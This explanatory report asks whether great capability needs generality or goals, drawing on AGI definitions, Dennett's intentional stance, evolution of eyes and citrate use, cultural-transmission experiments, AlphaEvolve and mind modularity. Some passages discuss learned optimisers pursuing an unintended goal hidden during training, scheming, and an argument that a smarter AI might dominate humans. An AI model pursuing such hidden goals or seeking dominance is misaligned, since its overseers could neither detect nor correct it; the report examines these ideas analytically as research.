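# Does powerful behaviour require general intelligence or goals?

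## What do power, generality and goal-directedness mean?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine that could match people across most kinds of mental work. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of that paper. Discussions of what such a machine might do, or what could go wrong with it, often picture a single mind that understands many subjects and pursues its own aims. Many powerful things are nothing like that. Evolution produced eyes and brains without planning them, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperforms top scientists at that one job. It is therefore an open question whether an AI system must be general, or must have goals, to do very impressive or very harmful things.

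The question contains four separate claims, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another:

- Great capability requires generality.
- Great capability requires goals.
- Generality itself requires goals.
- Danger requires generality or goals.

If capability requires generality and generality requires goals, then capability requires goals, but capability could require goals even if one of the first two claims were false. AlphaFold is arguably a narrow program without goals that beats every human at one task. If so, capability does not always require generality or goals, though any general system might still need goals. The claims about capability still worth debating would then concern particular kinds of task, such as long projects that meet obstacles nobody could list in advance.

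Danger is also a separate property. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines "Pandemic AI" as an AI that can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and treats it as a different category from AGI, so a system might fit either category without fitting the other.

### Capability

Power here means capability, or what a system can bring about or solve, whatever goes on inside it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) also judge systems by what they accomplish rather than how they do it, in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that sorts systems into "Levels of AGI". The definition leaves out how a system works because if "powerful" meant "good at planning", power would require planning by definition.

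What a system can bring about depends partly on what it can act on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars, although the two might run identical software.

### Two senses of generality

The simpler sense of generality is breadth of existing skill. Morris and colleagues define it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so a "Competent AGI" would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* scores systems on ten equally weighted broad abilities. Evaluators can check a system against such a list, but the list has no natural end, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that a very large collection of narrow abilities could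 come close to meeting a breadth definition without having the property it was meant to capture.

The other sense is the ability to master new tasks. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses chess to argue for it. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. We can't infer this ability from a strong chess program, because its skill may come from the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, they can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task. Chollet therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills.

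*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest in a line of tests that grew out of his paper, puts a system into interactive environments it has never seen and counts the actions it needs to solve them, so blindly trying everything lowers its score. A system beats the test if, averaged across all the private environments, it is at least as efficient as humans.

A system can be very general in one sense and much less so in the other. A library of a million specialist programs with a perfect index would have an enormous range of skills but no way to acquire a new one. A bright six-year-old can do far fewer things but readily learns more.

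Judgements of real systems differ according to the same distinction. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current AI already counts as AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition it considers, the claim held only under one based on task performance, and did not hold under one based on acquiring skills. A single author did all the scoring, using results from 2024 and 2025 that newer models have since surpassed. However, because the definitions differ in what they measure, a higher score on one measure would not settle the question.

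In this report, "general intelligence" means the ability to perform well across many unrelated kinds of task, including new ones. It seems sensible to include new tasks, as Morris and colleagues do when they count learning new skills among the tasks a general system must manage. General intelligence comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a scale from 0 to 5, on which a program that masters a single game scores 1 and a system that can do the whole range of human cognitive work scores 5.

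Some definitions of intelligence mention goals, which could settle one of the four claims by definition rather than evidence. Chollet recounts that Legg and Marcus Hutter summarised some 70 definitions as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under that wording, generality requires goals by definition. Chollet's own definition doesn't mention goals. Burnell and colleagues take an intermediate position, since their ten faculties of general intelligence include "executive functions", abilities such as planning that support goal-directed behaviour. But a system could have the skill of pursuing goals on request without having any standing goal of its own.

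### Goals in behaviour and goals in mechanism

Goal-directedness is the tendency to steer towards an outcome and to change course when something blocks the way. An observer can check for it from outside by watching behaviour. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes the idea more useful by linking it to explanation. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sensory cues. No single chemical explanation covers just those movements, but they share the goal of finding food. A simple thermostat closes a switch when the temperature drops, and explaining the switch leaves nothing for a goal to explain.

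Many systems only look goal-directed. *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls them "sphex-ish", after a digger wasp known for its rigid routines. A sphex-ish system follows rules that work in familiar cases instead of working out consequences, and it stops promoting its apparent goal when conditions change a little.

Slime mould is a harder case. This single-celled organism has no brain or nervous system, yet it finds the shortest path through a maze to food, and when researchers cut that path it quickly finds the second-best one. By the behavioural test it has a goal. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, shows how a control theorist might nonetheless model it, with one equation for each segment of the organism's tubes:

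dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the density of living material in segment i, ρᵢ* is a set level that depends on nutrients, and j runs over the neighbouring segments. The density in each segment moves towards its set level at a rate α and towards the density of its neighbours at a rate β. The equation has no term for a route through the maze.

Behaviour is too weak a test for some purposes, so *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its mechanism. A system qualifies only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching. The paper similarly treats natural selection as an optimiser whose products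 mostly follow ready-made heuristics, with humans among the exceptions.

Their maze example shows why a program's internal workings matter. Suppose a program learns to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" fit its training equally well. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the program may navigate competently to a red object instead of the door. Watching it in the old mazes would not have revealed which goal it had.

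The mechanistic definition also has a problem, because a neural network's goals may not be stored in a separate place. *Scheming AIs* distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, in which the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, from a "messy" kind in which goals, beliefs and capabilities run together. Hubinger and colleagues concede that they do not know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent aims.

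### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) proposed a way to talk about a system's goals without examining its internal workings. He considers a person playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. The player could in principle use the laws of physics to trace the electrical energy through the machine. Dennett calls this approach the physical stance, and it is hopeless in practice. The player could instead take the design stance, which means following the program's instructions and assuming that every part works as designed. Even in 1971, the best chess programs had become too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

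The remaining way to predict the computer's move is to ask which move would be best for something that has information about the position and is trying to win. When we take this approach, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, we treat the system as rational, ascribe beliefs and desires to it, and work out what it should do. The prediction is the same whether or not the computer really has desires. Dennett regards the choice of stance as pragmatic, so a player can take the intentional stance and a repairer the physical one without contradicting each other. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises his position as holding that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the stance predicts the system for a given observer.

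The worry is that this counts too many things as having goals. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that any behaviour fits some goal or other. On a generous reading, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Mathematically, a reward function that gives zero to every outcome is consistent with everything a system might do, because no action scores worse than any other. Describing a system as having goals is therefore justified only if it predicts behaviour better than the alternatives. It does for the chess computer, but for the rock it adds nothing to the physics. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formal measure, though *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that any such measure can be objective.

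### Supplied and persistent goals

A language model that spends an hour booking a trip, trying another airline when one site fails, is steering towards an outcome. If the user then asks for a poem and the model drops the trip to write one, booking the trip was a supplied goal, meaning one that a user or another program sets and a new instruction replaces. A persistent goal is one that a system keeps across situations and instructions.

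The agents in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) work under human supervision on goals that humans define, and one of them might carry out an entire literature review from a single query. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reserves "true agency" for something closer to persistence, an internal drive rather than a response to the immediate context. Such a drive does not require intelligence, since bacteria and the Venus flytrap organise their behaviour around lasting biological objectives. The paper treats this drive as a threat but also as a possible benefit, because it could give people a better reason to trust a system with a task if the system had the right objective.

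How persistently a system pursues a goal is a poor guide to how ambitious the goal is. A chess engine plays to win whatever anyone tells it, but its goal is limited to the game. A goal supplied to a system can still be long, complicated and harmful. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity, a system reaches the second-highest grade by balancing and sequencing many difficult subgoals. Only systems at the highest grade also generate their own goals without limit.

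### Five cases

| | Goalless | Goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A calculator; a protein-structure predictor | A chess engine |
| General | A language model answering one question | The same model running as an agent |

A calculator and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold are in the same cell of the table because both are narrow and neither is goal-directed, but Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold as superhuman. Capability varies independently of generality and goal-directedness. AlphaFold takes a sequence of amino acids and returns a three-dimensional structure, but it does nothing to make the protein fold that way. A chess engine such as Stockfish is goal-directed by the mechanistic definition, because it searches through possible moves for ones that score well. When an opponent blocks one line of attack, it looks for another.

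The language model is the least certain entry. When it answers one question, it produces text and stops, without having to get round any obstacle. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* accordingly does not count ChatGPT alone as agentic. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, however, gave the stand-alone ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity and gave AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, only a 2. Their scale reflects how complicated a request a system can handle, which does not require the system to steer towards anything afterwards. A model may also run some kind of search while composing a single answer, which an outside observer would not see.

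Tools, memory and a program that keeps calling the model turn it into an agent that can act, look at the result and try again. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that such additions can change the profile of the same base model. Their ratings, which cover models that are now old, suggest that generality and goal complexity need not rise together. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 scores 3 on both. It is less clear whether the two can still vary separately at much higher levels of capability, and current examples of all four combinations of high and low do not prove that they can.

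### Where the system ends

Suppose an engineer builds a calculator's arithmetic chip into an aircraft's autopilot. The chip works as it did before, taking in numbers and giving out results. The autopilot holds a heading and steers back when a gust pushes the aircraft off course. Whether an observer finds a goal-directed system therefore depends on whether they draw its boundary around the whole autopilot or only around the chip, which is narrow and has no goals.

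Abel and colleagues think this problem is general. On their account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a prior choice by the observer. In an example they borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand counts as part of the person for some activities and part of the surroundings for others. Similarly, the boundary of a neural network could include every layer or only the last few.

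The same doubt applies to a language-model agent. The model produces text, and a surrounding program carries out actions, stores notes and calls the model again, so the steering may belong to this loop rather than to the model. Judgements of generality also depend on what is counted as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

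*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that Abel and colleagues' view makes agency a matter of perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It ranks information processing into three classes and argues that a system cannot have genuine agency unless it is capable of the highest. The objection has some force against Abel and colleagues' stronger statement that the observer's choices are arbitrary, but less against the point about boundaries. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet people who agree on the frame can still measure it incorrectly. The purpose of the inquiry also usually fixes the boundary, since someone who wants to know where the aircraft will go has no reason to examine the chip alone. But anyone who claims that an AI achieved a result without goals has to specify which system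 they mean, because "the chip has no goal" and "the autopilot has one" are both true.

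## How can evolution produce complex designs without intelligence?

Natural selection produces complex designs that nobody planned. Suppose some rattlesnakes have slightly louder rattles than others because of mutations, which are errors in copying genes that occur whether or not they would be useful. A loud snake's young tend to inherit the louder rattle. If predators avoid loud snakes, those snakes leave more young on average, so the genes for loud rattles become more common with each generation until nearly every snake has them.

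Selection can accumulate useful mutations one at a time. Each can spread through the population before the next occurs, so the next can add to it. A thousand useful mutations therefore don't have to turn up together in one animal, which would almost never happen.

In the essay *An Alien God*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky stresses that nothing outside the genes decides which genes would be helpful. An engineer might have designed human taste so that fatty food became less delicious as a person gained weight. But calories were reliably scarce for our ancestors, and people who loved fatty food left more descendants. Each breeding population also evolves separately, which is why foxes get better at catching rabbits while rabbits get better at escaping foxes.

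Whether selection has a goal depends on whether we judge it by its behaviour or its mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues call it an optimiser, and out of many variants it does keep those that reproduce best. It can even seem to steer round obstacles, as when an antibiotic kills most of a bacterial population and the survivors' descendants resist the drug. But nothing in the population represents reproduction as a goal or compares ways of achieving it, just as the equation for the slime mould has no term for a route through the maze.

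### From a light-sensitive patch to an eye

An eye seems to need all its parts at once, so it is a good test of whether small steps can produce a complex design. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a protective layer above and dark pigment below. They looked for a series of small changes that would each let the patch detect more detail in a scene. In their sequence, the patch sinks into a cup, which shows the direction of light. The cup's opening narrows, which sharpens the image, and a denser region in the opening becomes a lens.

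They divided this series into steps that each changed one measurement, such as a length or the density of a protein, by 1%. The whole route took 1,829 steps. Multiplied together, they amount to a change by a factor of about 80 million:

1.01^1829 ≈ 80,000,000

Nilsson and Pelger did not assume that a population would manage a whole step in one generation. They took half of the variation in a trait to be heritable, set the spread of the trait at 1% of its average, and chose a very weak strength of selection, 0.01. The change per generation is the product of these numbers, 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 0.005%. The number of generations n then follows from

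1.00005^n ≈ 80,000,000

which gives n ≈ 364,000. For a small animal that breeds once a year, that is less than 400,000 years.

This is a calculation about a possible route, though *The Evolution of Complex Organs* notes that people sometimes wrongly call it a simulation. The calculation assumes that selection favours sharper vision throughout. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* lets users vary the assumptions, and its preliminary analyses support the original result. It also notes that the model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye. An animal also needs nerve circuits that can use the image. The estimate therefore makes it plausible that eyes could evolve quickly by small useful steps, but it does not show how long any real eye took.

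### Citrate in Lenski's flasks

Bacteria reproduce fast enough for biologists to watch a new ability evolve. Richard Lenski filled 12 flasks with the gut bacterium *E. coli* on 24 February 1988, according to Michigan State University's history of the experiment. Each day the experiment runs, someone moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria double nearly seven times before the next transfer.

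The liquid in the flasks contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about 12 times as much citrate, which they can't use when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) describes how one of the 12 populations began to use citrate after about 31,500 generations. A mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, and the copy put the gene for a citrate transporter next to a genetic switch that is active in oxygen. At first the bacteria could take in only a small part of the citrate. Further mutations improved this ability, and by 33,000 generations descendants that could use all of it dominated the flask. None of the other 11 populations had evolved the ability when the Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* reported on the experiment in 2024.

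In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, Blount (2011) restarted evolution from frozen samples to find out why the ability to use citrate was so rare. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to produce them, so earlier mutations must have made the ability more likely to evolve.

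Leon and colleagues later built the crucial gene arrangement and inserted it into bacteria from different points in the population's history. It gave an advantage of only about 2% in the bacteria in which it first evolved, and perhaps 1% in the original strain. Bacteria with such a small advantage would have been outcompeted and driven extinct by those with other mutations, available at the time, that improved growth on glucose. The arrangement was harmful in 11 of 23 later samples, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%. The new ability became likely only after further mutations had removed this harm and adaptation to glucose had slowed.

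Selection produced a new ability without foresight, but for decades it left a large supply of food untouched in 11 of the 12 flasks. Leon and colleagues knew which gene to move, so they could give the original strain a rudimentary version of the ability directly. Even the successful design is clumsy, and a study in the publication list of the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) found substantial cell death among the citrate users.

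### The price of having no foresight

The human retina shows one limit of evolution as a designer. Its light-sensitive cells are at the back, and the nerves run in front of them and out through a hole, which leaves a blind spot. *An Alien God* explains why selection can't turn the retina round. A mutation that reversed the cells without also rerouting the nerves would leave the animal blind, however good the finished redesign might be. Every intermediate form has to survive and compete, whereas an engineer can take a machine apart and accept that it won't work until it is back together.

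Good mutations also usually disappear. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky uses a result that goes back to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane in 1927. Suppose that carriers of a mutation have 1 + s times as many children as everyone else, and let p be the chance that a single new mutation eventually spreads through the population. The mutation dies out only if every child's line of descent dies out. If the number of children varies at random around its average, this means that

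1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

and when s is small, the solution is approximately

p = 2s

A mutation that gives a 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, therefore has a 6% chance of spreading. In the other 94% of cases its first few carriers happen to die young or leave too few descendants.

It may then be a long time before the same mutation occurs again. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million DNA letters per generation, a particular error turns up about once in 100 generations. At 6% a try, the average wait for a success is nearly 1,700 generations. The mutation still has to spread, which in a population of N takes about

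2 ln(N) / s

generations, or roughly 920 here. For a species with 25 years between generations, this comes to about 65,000 years for one change that was useful from the start.

Complex designs are even harder to evolve when their parts depend on each other. Suppose that gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. In practice, A must first become common, which can take a thousand generations, before B can begin to spread. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation in the Lenski evolution experiment* likewise says that most populations are likely to follow only paths with no harmful intermediate step.

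Nothing that one species evolves helps another, either, so a better snake venom doesn't help foxes. Yudkowsky contrasts evolution with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and posts the code online for anyone to copy.

Evolution is good evidence that great capability doesn't require intelligence or represented goals, but much weaker evidence that an unintelligent process could achieve the same things on a human timescale. Evolution had billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms, and it could only reach designs that were useful at every intermediate stage.

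### Improving a wheel without understanding it

People copy tools and techniques from each other, alter them, and keep the versions that work, so culture can also accumulate improvements, perhaps without anyone understanding them. Researchers tested this at the Catholic University of Lille with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. Each of its four spokes held a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible designs. Weights near the axle help the wheel gain speed, but an off-centre arrangement can give it a better start, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between the two.

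The researchers put 70 students into 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth (the maximum possible was about 154). The average prediction score barely changed, from 4.60 out of ten for the first students to 4.47 for the fifth.

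Another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. This made no noticeable difference to how quickly the wheels improved. Of the 56 theories that students inherited, only six covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying designs that would have shown the other factor's effect.

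François Osiurak's team in Lyon built a similar wheel but found that understanding rose along with speed. Their study, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, used longer tests of understanding, with 24 questions, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. A later paper, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, contrasts blind copying with the idea that learners reconstruct how a technique works, which lets them reach good solutions even when the technique is passed on imperfectly.

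A third team, in Gothenburg, ran the experiment with 90 participants in 18 chains (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). The wheels again got faster, and scores on the ten questions again had no relation to speed. But when the researchers graded the participants' written theories from 0 to 4, higher grades were associated with faster wheels, and the grades rose over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

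That seems a fair criticism of the claim that understanding did not improve, but it doesn't establish that understanding made the wheels faster. Someone who inherits a fast wheel with its weights close to the axle can easily write that wheels go faster with the weights there. The Lille students mostly tried sensible designs, and their answers were somewhat better than guesses, so they weren't searching blindly either.

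One person with 25 tries might do as well as a chain of five people with five tries each. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), whose first author also led the Lille experiment, acknowledge that few studies have given lone learners as much time as a whole group. They doubt that equal time makes the comparison fair, because a lone learner remembers everything but may get bored, while a newcomer must spend time learning what others already know. They still hold that cumulative culture needs only the selective copying of successful solutions.

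Copying successful designs certainly helps people improve their own. Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022), in *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology*, asked people to design virtual arrowheads that could score up to 1,000. The participants were much better at copying good arrowheads than at learning from bad ones. In the second of three rounds, people who could see better designs than their own averaged 822, compared with 626 for people who worked alone. People who saw only worse designs averaged 638, although simulations indicated that simple rules could extract useful information from failures.

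None of these experiments removed intelligence or goals. The participants were adults who already knew a good deal about objects, and they were trying to make a fast wheel or a good arrowhead. The Lille result supports a narrower claim, that a group can arrive at a design that is better than its members' explanations of it.

### Did general intelligence make humans dominant?

Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on what we do. People often attribute this to our greater intelligence, and argue that an AI with much greater general intelligence than ours might end up in the same position over us. But if human dominance came mostly from culture, it is weaker evidence for the power of individual intelligence than it seems.

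In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that culture can produce complex techniques without anyone needing to understand why they work. One example is bitter manioc, a root that can poison people with cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, and leave part of it to stand for days before they cook it. Just boiling it would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, so a clever cook experimenting alone would have good reason to skip the other steps. But enough poison would remain to cause harm over many years. Henrich also cites tests in which children of about two and a half did no better than chimpanzees at problems about space, quantity and causes, but were far better at learning from someone else.

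On this view, a human group is capable mainly because each generation inherits techniques that no member could have invented. The rival view is that humans spread across the world because individuals could reason about causes, plan and invent. Högberg and colleagues think social learning and causal reasoning evolved together and can't be separated.

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* estimates how much faster culture can advance than genes. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothesised sudden jump in AI capabilities, which some people expect by analogy with the rise of humans. Pope supposes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn passes into lasting culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.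 This estimate is very rough, since nobody knows how an update in a brain compares with a generation of selection, but culture would still be much faster even if the estimate were far too high. Human abilities could have grown rapidly once people began to pass on what they learned, without an equally large jump in individual intelligence.

Culture doesn't fully answer the argument from dominance. Derex and colleagues report that chimpanzees can maintain traditions and that even pigeons show some form of cumulative culture, but neither species has built anything like a kayak. Something about individual human minds must explain the difference. It may be a talent for copying and teaching rather than for general reasoning, and some evolutionary psychologists think selection built the mind largely from specialised mechanisms. Explicit theories also matter more for some technologies than for others.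 People may have improved bows for generations without knowing the physics, but engineers relied on physics, not just on copying and improving earlier rockets, to reach the Moon.

I would therefore not infer from human history that one very intelligent machine, isolated from everyone else's knowledge, would dominate the world.

Human history gives us more reason to take seriously AI systems that start out trained on much of human culture and can copy what they learn to one another.

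### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) combines selection with heavily guided variation. A user supplies a working program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions from a store and passes them, with their scores, to a language model, which proposes changes. It then tests each new program, keeps promising ones in the store, and repeats the cycle many times.

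This process found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes. It also produced a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

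The language model avoids much of the trial and error that natural selection requires. It can change several interdependent parts of a program in one edit, while no single mutation can do the same for the retina. It also draws on what people have written about programming and mathematics, so a much larger share of its variants are worth testing. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025), a later system of the same type, needed only 150 attempts to find a record-setting way to pack circles into a square.

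Selection still contributes something the model lacks. When DeepMind's researchers removed the evolutionary cycle and gave the model the same starting program every time, the results got worse. The results also got worse when they used only a smaller language model, so neither selection nor the model accounts for the performance alone. AlphaEvolve's results depend on how good its guesses are, whereas some psychologists describe human creativity, like evolution, as blind variation followed by selection.

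AlphaEvolve is poor evidence that discovery can happen without general intelligence, because a general language model writes the variants. It is better evidence that discovery doesn't require a system with its own goals. The test only returns a number, and the model only proposes the next edit. The loop as a whole does steer towards a higher score, but a user sets that goal by writing the test and can change it by writing a different one.

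The method works only where such a test exists and can be run thousands of times. A computer can count the multiplications in an algorithm almost instantly, but it can't try out thousands of versions of a ten-year drug programme and keep the best one.

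## Is the human mind a set of specialised mechanisms or a general reasoner?

One person can learn chess, tax law and surgery. General intelligence seems the obvious explanation, but a large collection of specialised mechanisms, each of which does one kind of task well and little else, might also explain it. If the human mind is such a collection, the most capable minds we know of work without a general reasoner, and an AI system might become as capable without one.

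### Fodor's modules

Psychologists call a specialised mechanism in a mind a module. The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of the debate in a 1983 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he counted a system as a module if it had most of these nine features to an appreciable degree:

- It handles a narrow range of subjects, such as faces or sentences.
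- It runs automatically, so an English speaker can't hear English as mere noise.
- The rest of the mind can't inspect its intermediate steps.
- It is fast, usually taking half a second or less.
- It is "encapsulated", which means that it uses only its inputs and its own store of information.
- Its outputs are simple, such as "dog" rather than "proton".
- It has its own circuits in the brain.
- It breaks down in characteristic ways, as when brain damage leaves an otherwise normal person unable to recognise faces.
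- It develops at a characteristic pace, as language does in children.

Encapsulation is the most important of these. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after we measure them, so the visual system apparently can't use what we have just learned.

Fodor thought that perception and language worked through modules, but that the systems that settle what we believe and do could not. Anything a person knows might bear on a question. In his example, facts about botany could bear on astronomy if we could think of a way to connect them. How well the evidence supports a belief also depends on how simply and plausibly that belief fits with everything else the person believes. A module can use only its own small store of information, so it couldn't make such judgements.

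Even perception may be less modular than Fodor thought. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word, listeners hear "wheel" in "the _eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "the _eel is on the orange". A brain region that researchers once thought was dedicated to faces also responds to cars and birds. But Fodor's main distinction is between modules that supply information and a general reasoner that uses it, and this doesn't require the modules to be perfectly encapsulated.

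### A mind made entirely of modules

Leda Cosmides, John Tooby, Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers rejected that division. They argued that specialised mechanisms also carry out reasoning and planning, a thesis called massive modularity. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue that selection favours specialists because different problems need different solutions. Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard but stand up and search the grass for a snake, so if it heard a single all-purpose alarm it would not know which to do.

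Cosmides and Tooby also make the stronger claim that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have evolved. One reason they give is that such a mind would have no usable standard of success. Suppose it somehow learned to avoid sex with relatives. It would have no way of knowing that it should still help them. It couldn't learn this from experience, because a behaviour's effect on the number of one's descendants may show up only over many generations.

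Their remaining reason is combinatorial explosion. If a learner can choose among b actions at each of n steps, the number of possible sequences is

bⁿ

Ten possible actions at each of 12 steps already make a trillion possible sequences. A learner with no built-in idea of which sequences are worth trying could never try them all.

These arguments seem stronger for specialised motives than for specialised reasoning. Hunger, disgust and sexual jealousy could each set a different standard of success, while one learning process worked out how to meet them all. A mind does need shortcuts to avoid combinatorial explosion, but they needn't be modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a system can have access to a huge store of information without searching all of it. It also credits the philosopher Richard Samuels with an alternative in which a few general mechanisms draw on a library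 of specialised programs.

Combinatorial explosion is also a problem for massive modularity. People learn calculus and how to fly aircraft, and evolution can't have prepared a module for every such task. Cosmides and Tooby reply that people succeed at modern tasks as a side effect of mechanisms that evolved for ancestral ones. The mechanisms may well have originated that way, but if one of them also lets people do calculus, it no longer does just one kind of task.

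A fully modular mind would also have to send each problem to the right module. Fodor objected that only a general mechanism could do this sorting, a difficulty that designers of networks of specialised AI agents also face. The psychologist Clark Barrett answered that modules could work like enzymes. Every module would have access to a shared pool of information but react only to the items that fitted it, so no single mechanism would have to handle every kind of item.

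Most supporters of massive modularity have not claimed that the mind consists only of specialised mechanisms. In *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* (2010), Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby describe specialised mechanisms that work "alongside general-purpose inferential tools". Carruthers calls the mind "massively, but by no means wholly, modular".

### Have the two sides been talking about the same thing?

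Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the whole debate is a misunderstanding. They distinguish three levels of describing a mind, much like Dennett's three stances. The intentional level describes a person who has beliefs and makes decisions, the functional level describes only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the implementational level describes neurons and chemistry.

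On their reading, Fodor was working at the intentional level, where modules are the parts of the mind that a central "I" does not control. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where there is no "I" and a module is any mechanism with a function. In this second sense, the claim that the mind consists of modules is almost trivially true, and Fodor's central reasoner is no objection to it.

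Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, agrees that people have used the word "modularity" inconsistently but denies that the disagreement is only about wording. Most supporters of massive modularity also claim that each module deals with a restricted subject, and some of their critics dispute that claim.

Egeland seems right that a factual question remains. Long-term memory has the function of storing information, which makes it a module in the evolutionary psychologists' broad sense. But it stores information about chess, cooking and friends alike, so it isn't specialised for any one of them. To find out how specialised human reasoning is, we need to know whether the same mechanisms handle different subjects.

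### The Wason selection task

The most famous evidence for a specialised reasoning mechanism comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards must we turn over to check whether all four follow the rule?

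The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students Wason tested on this kind of puzzle got it right.

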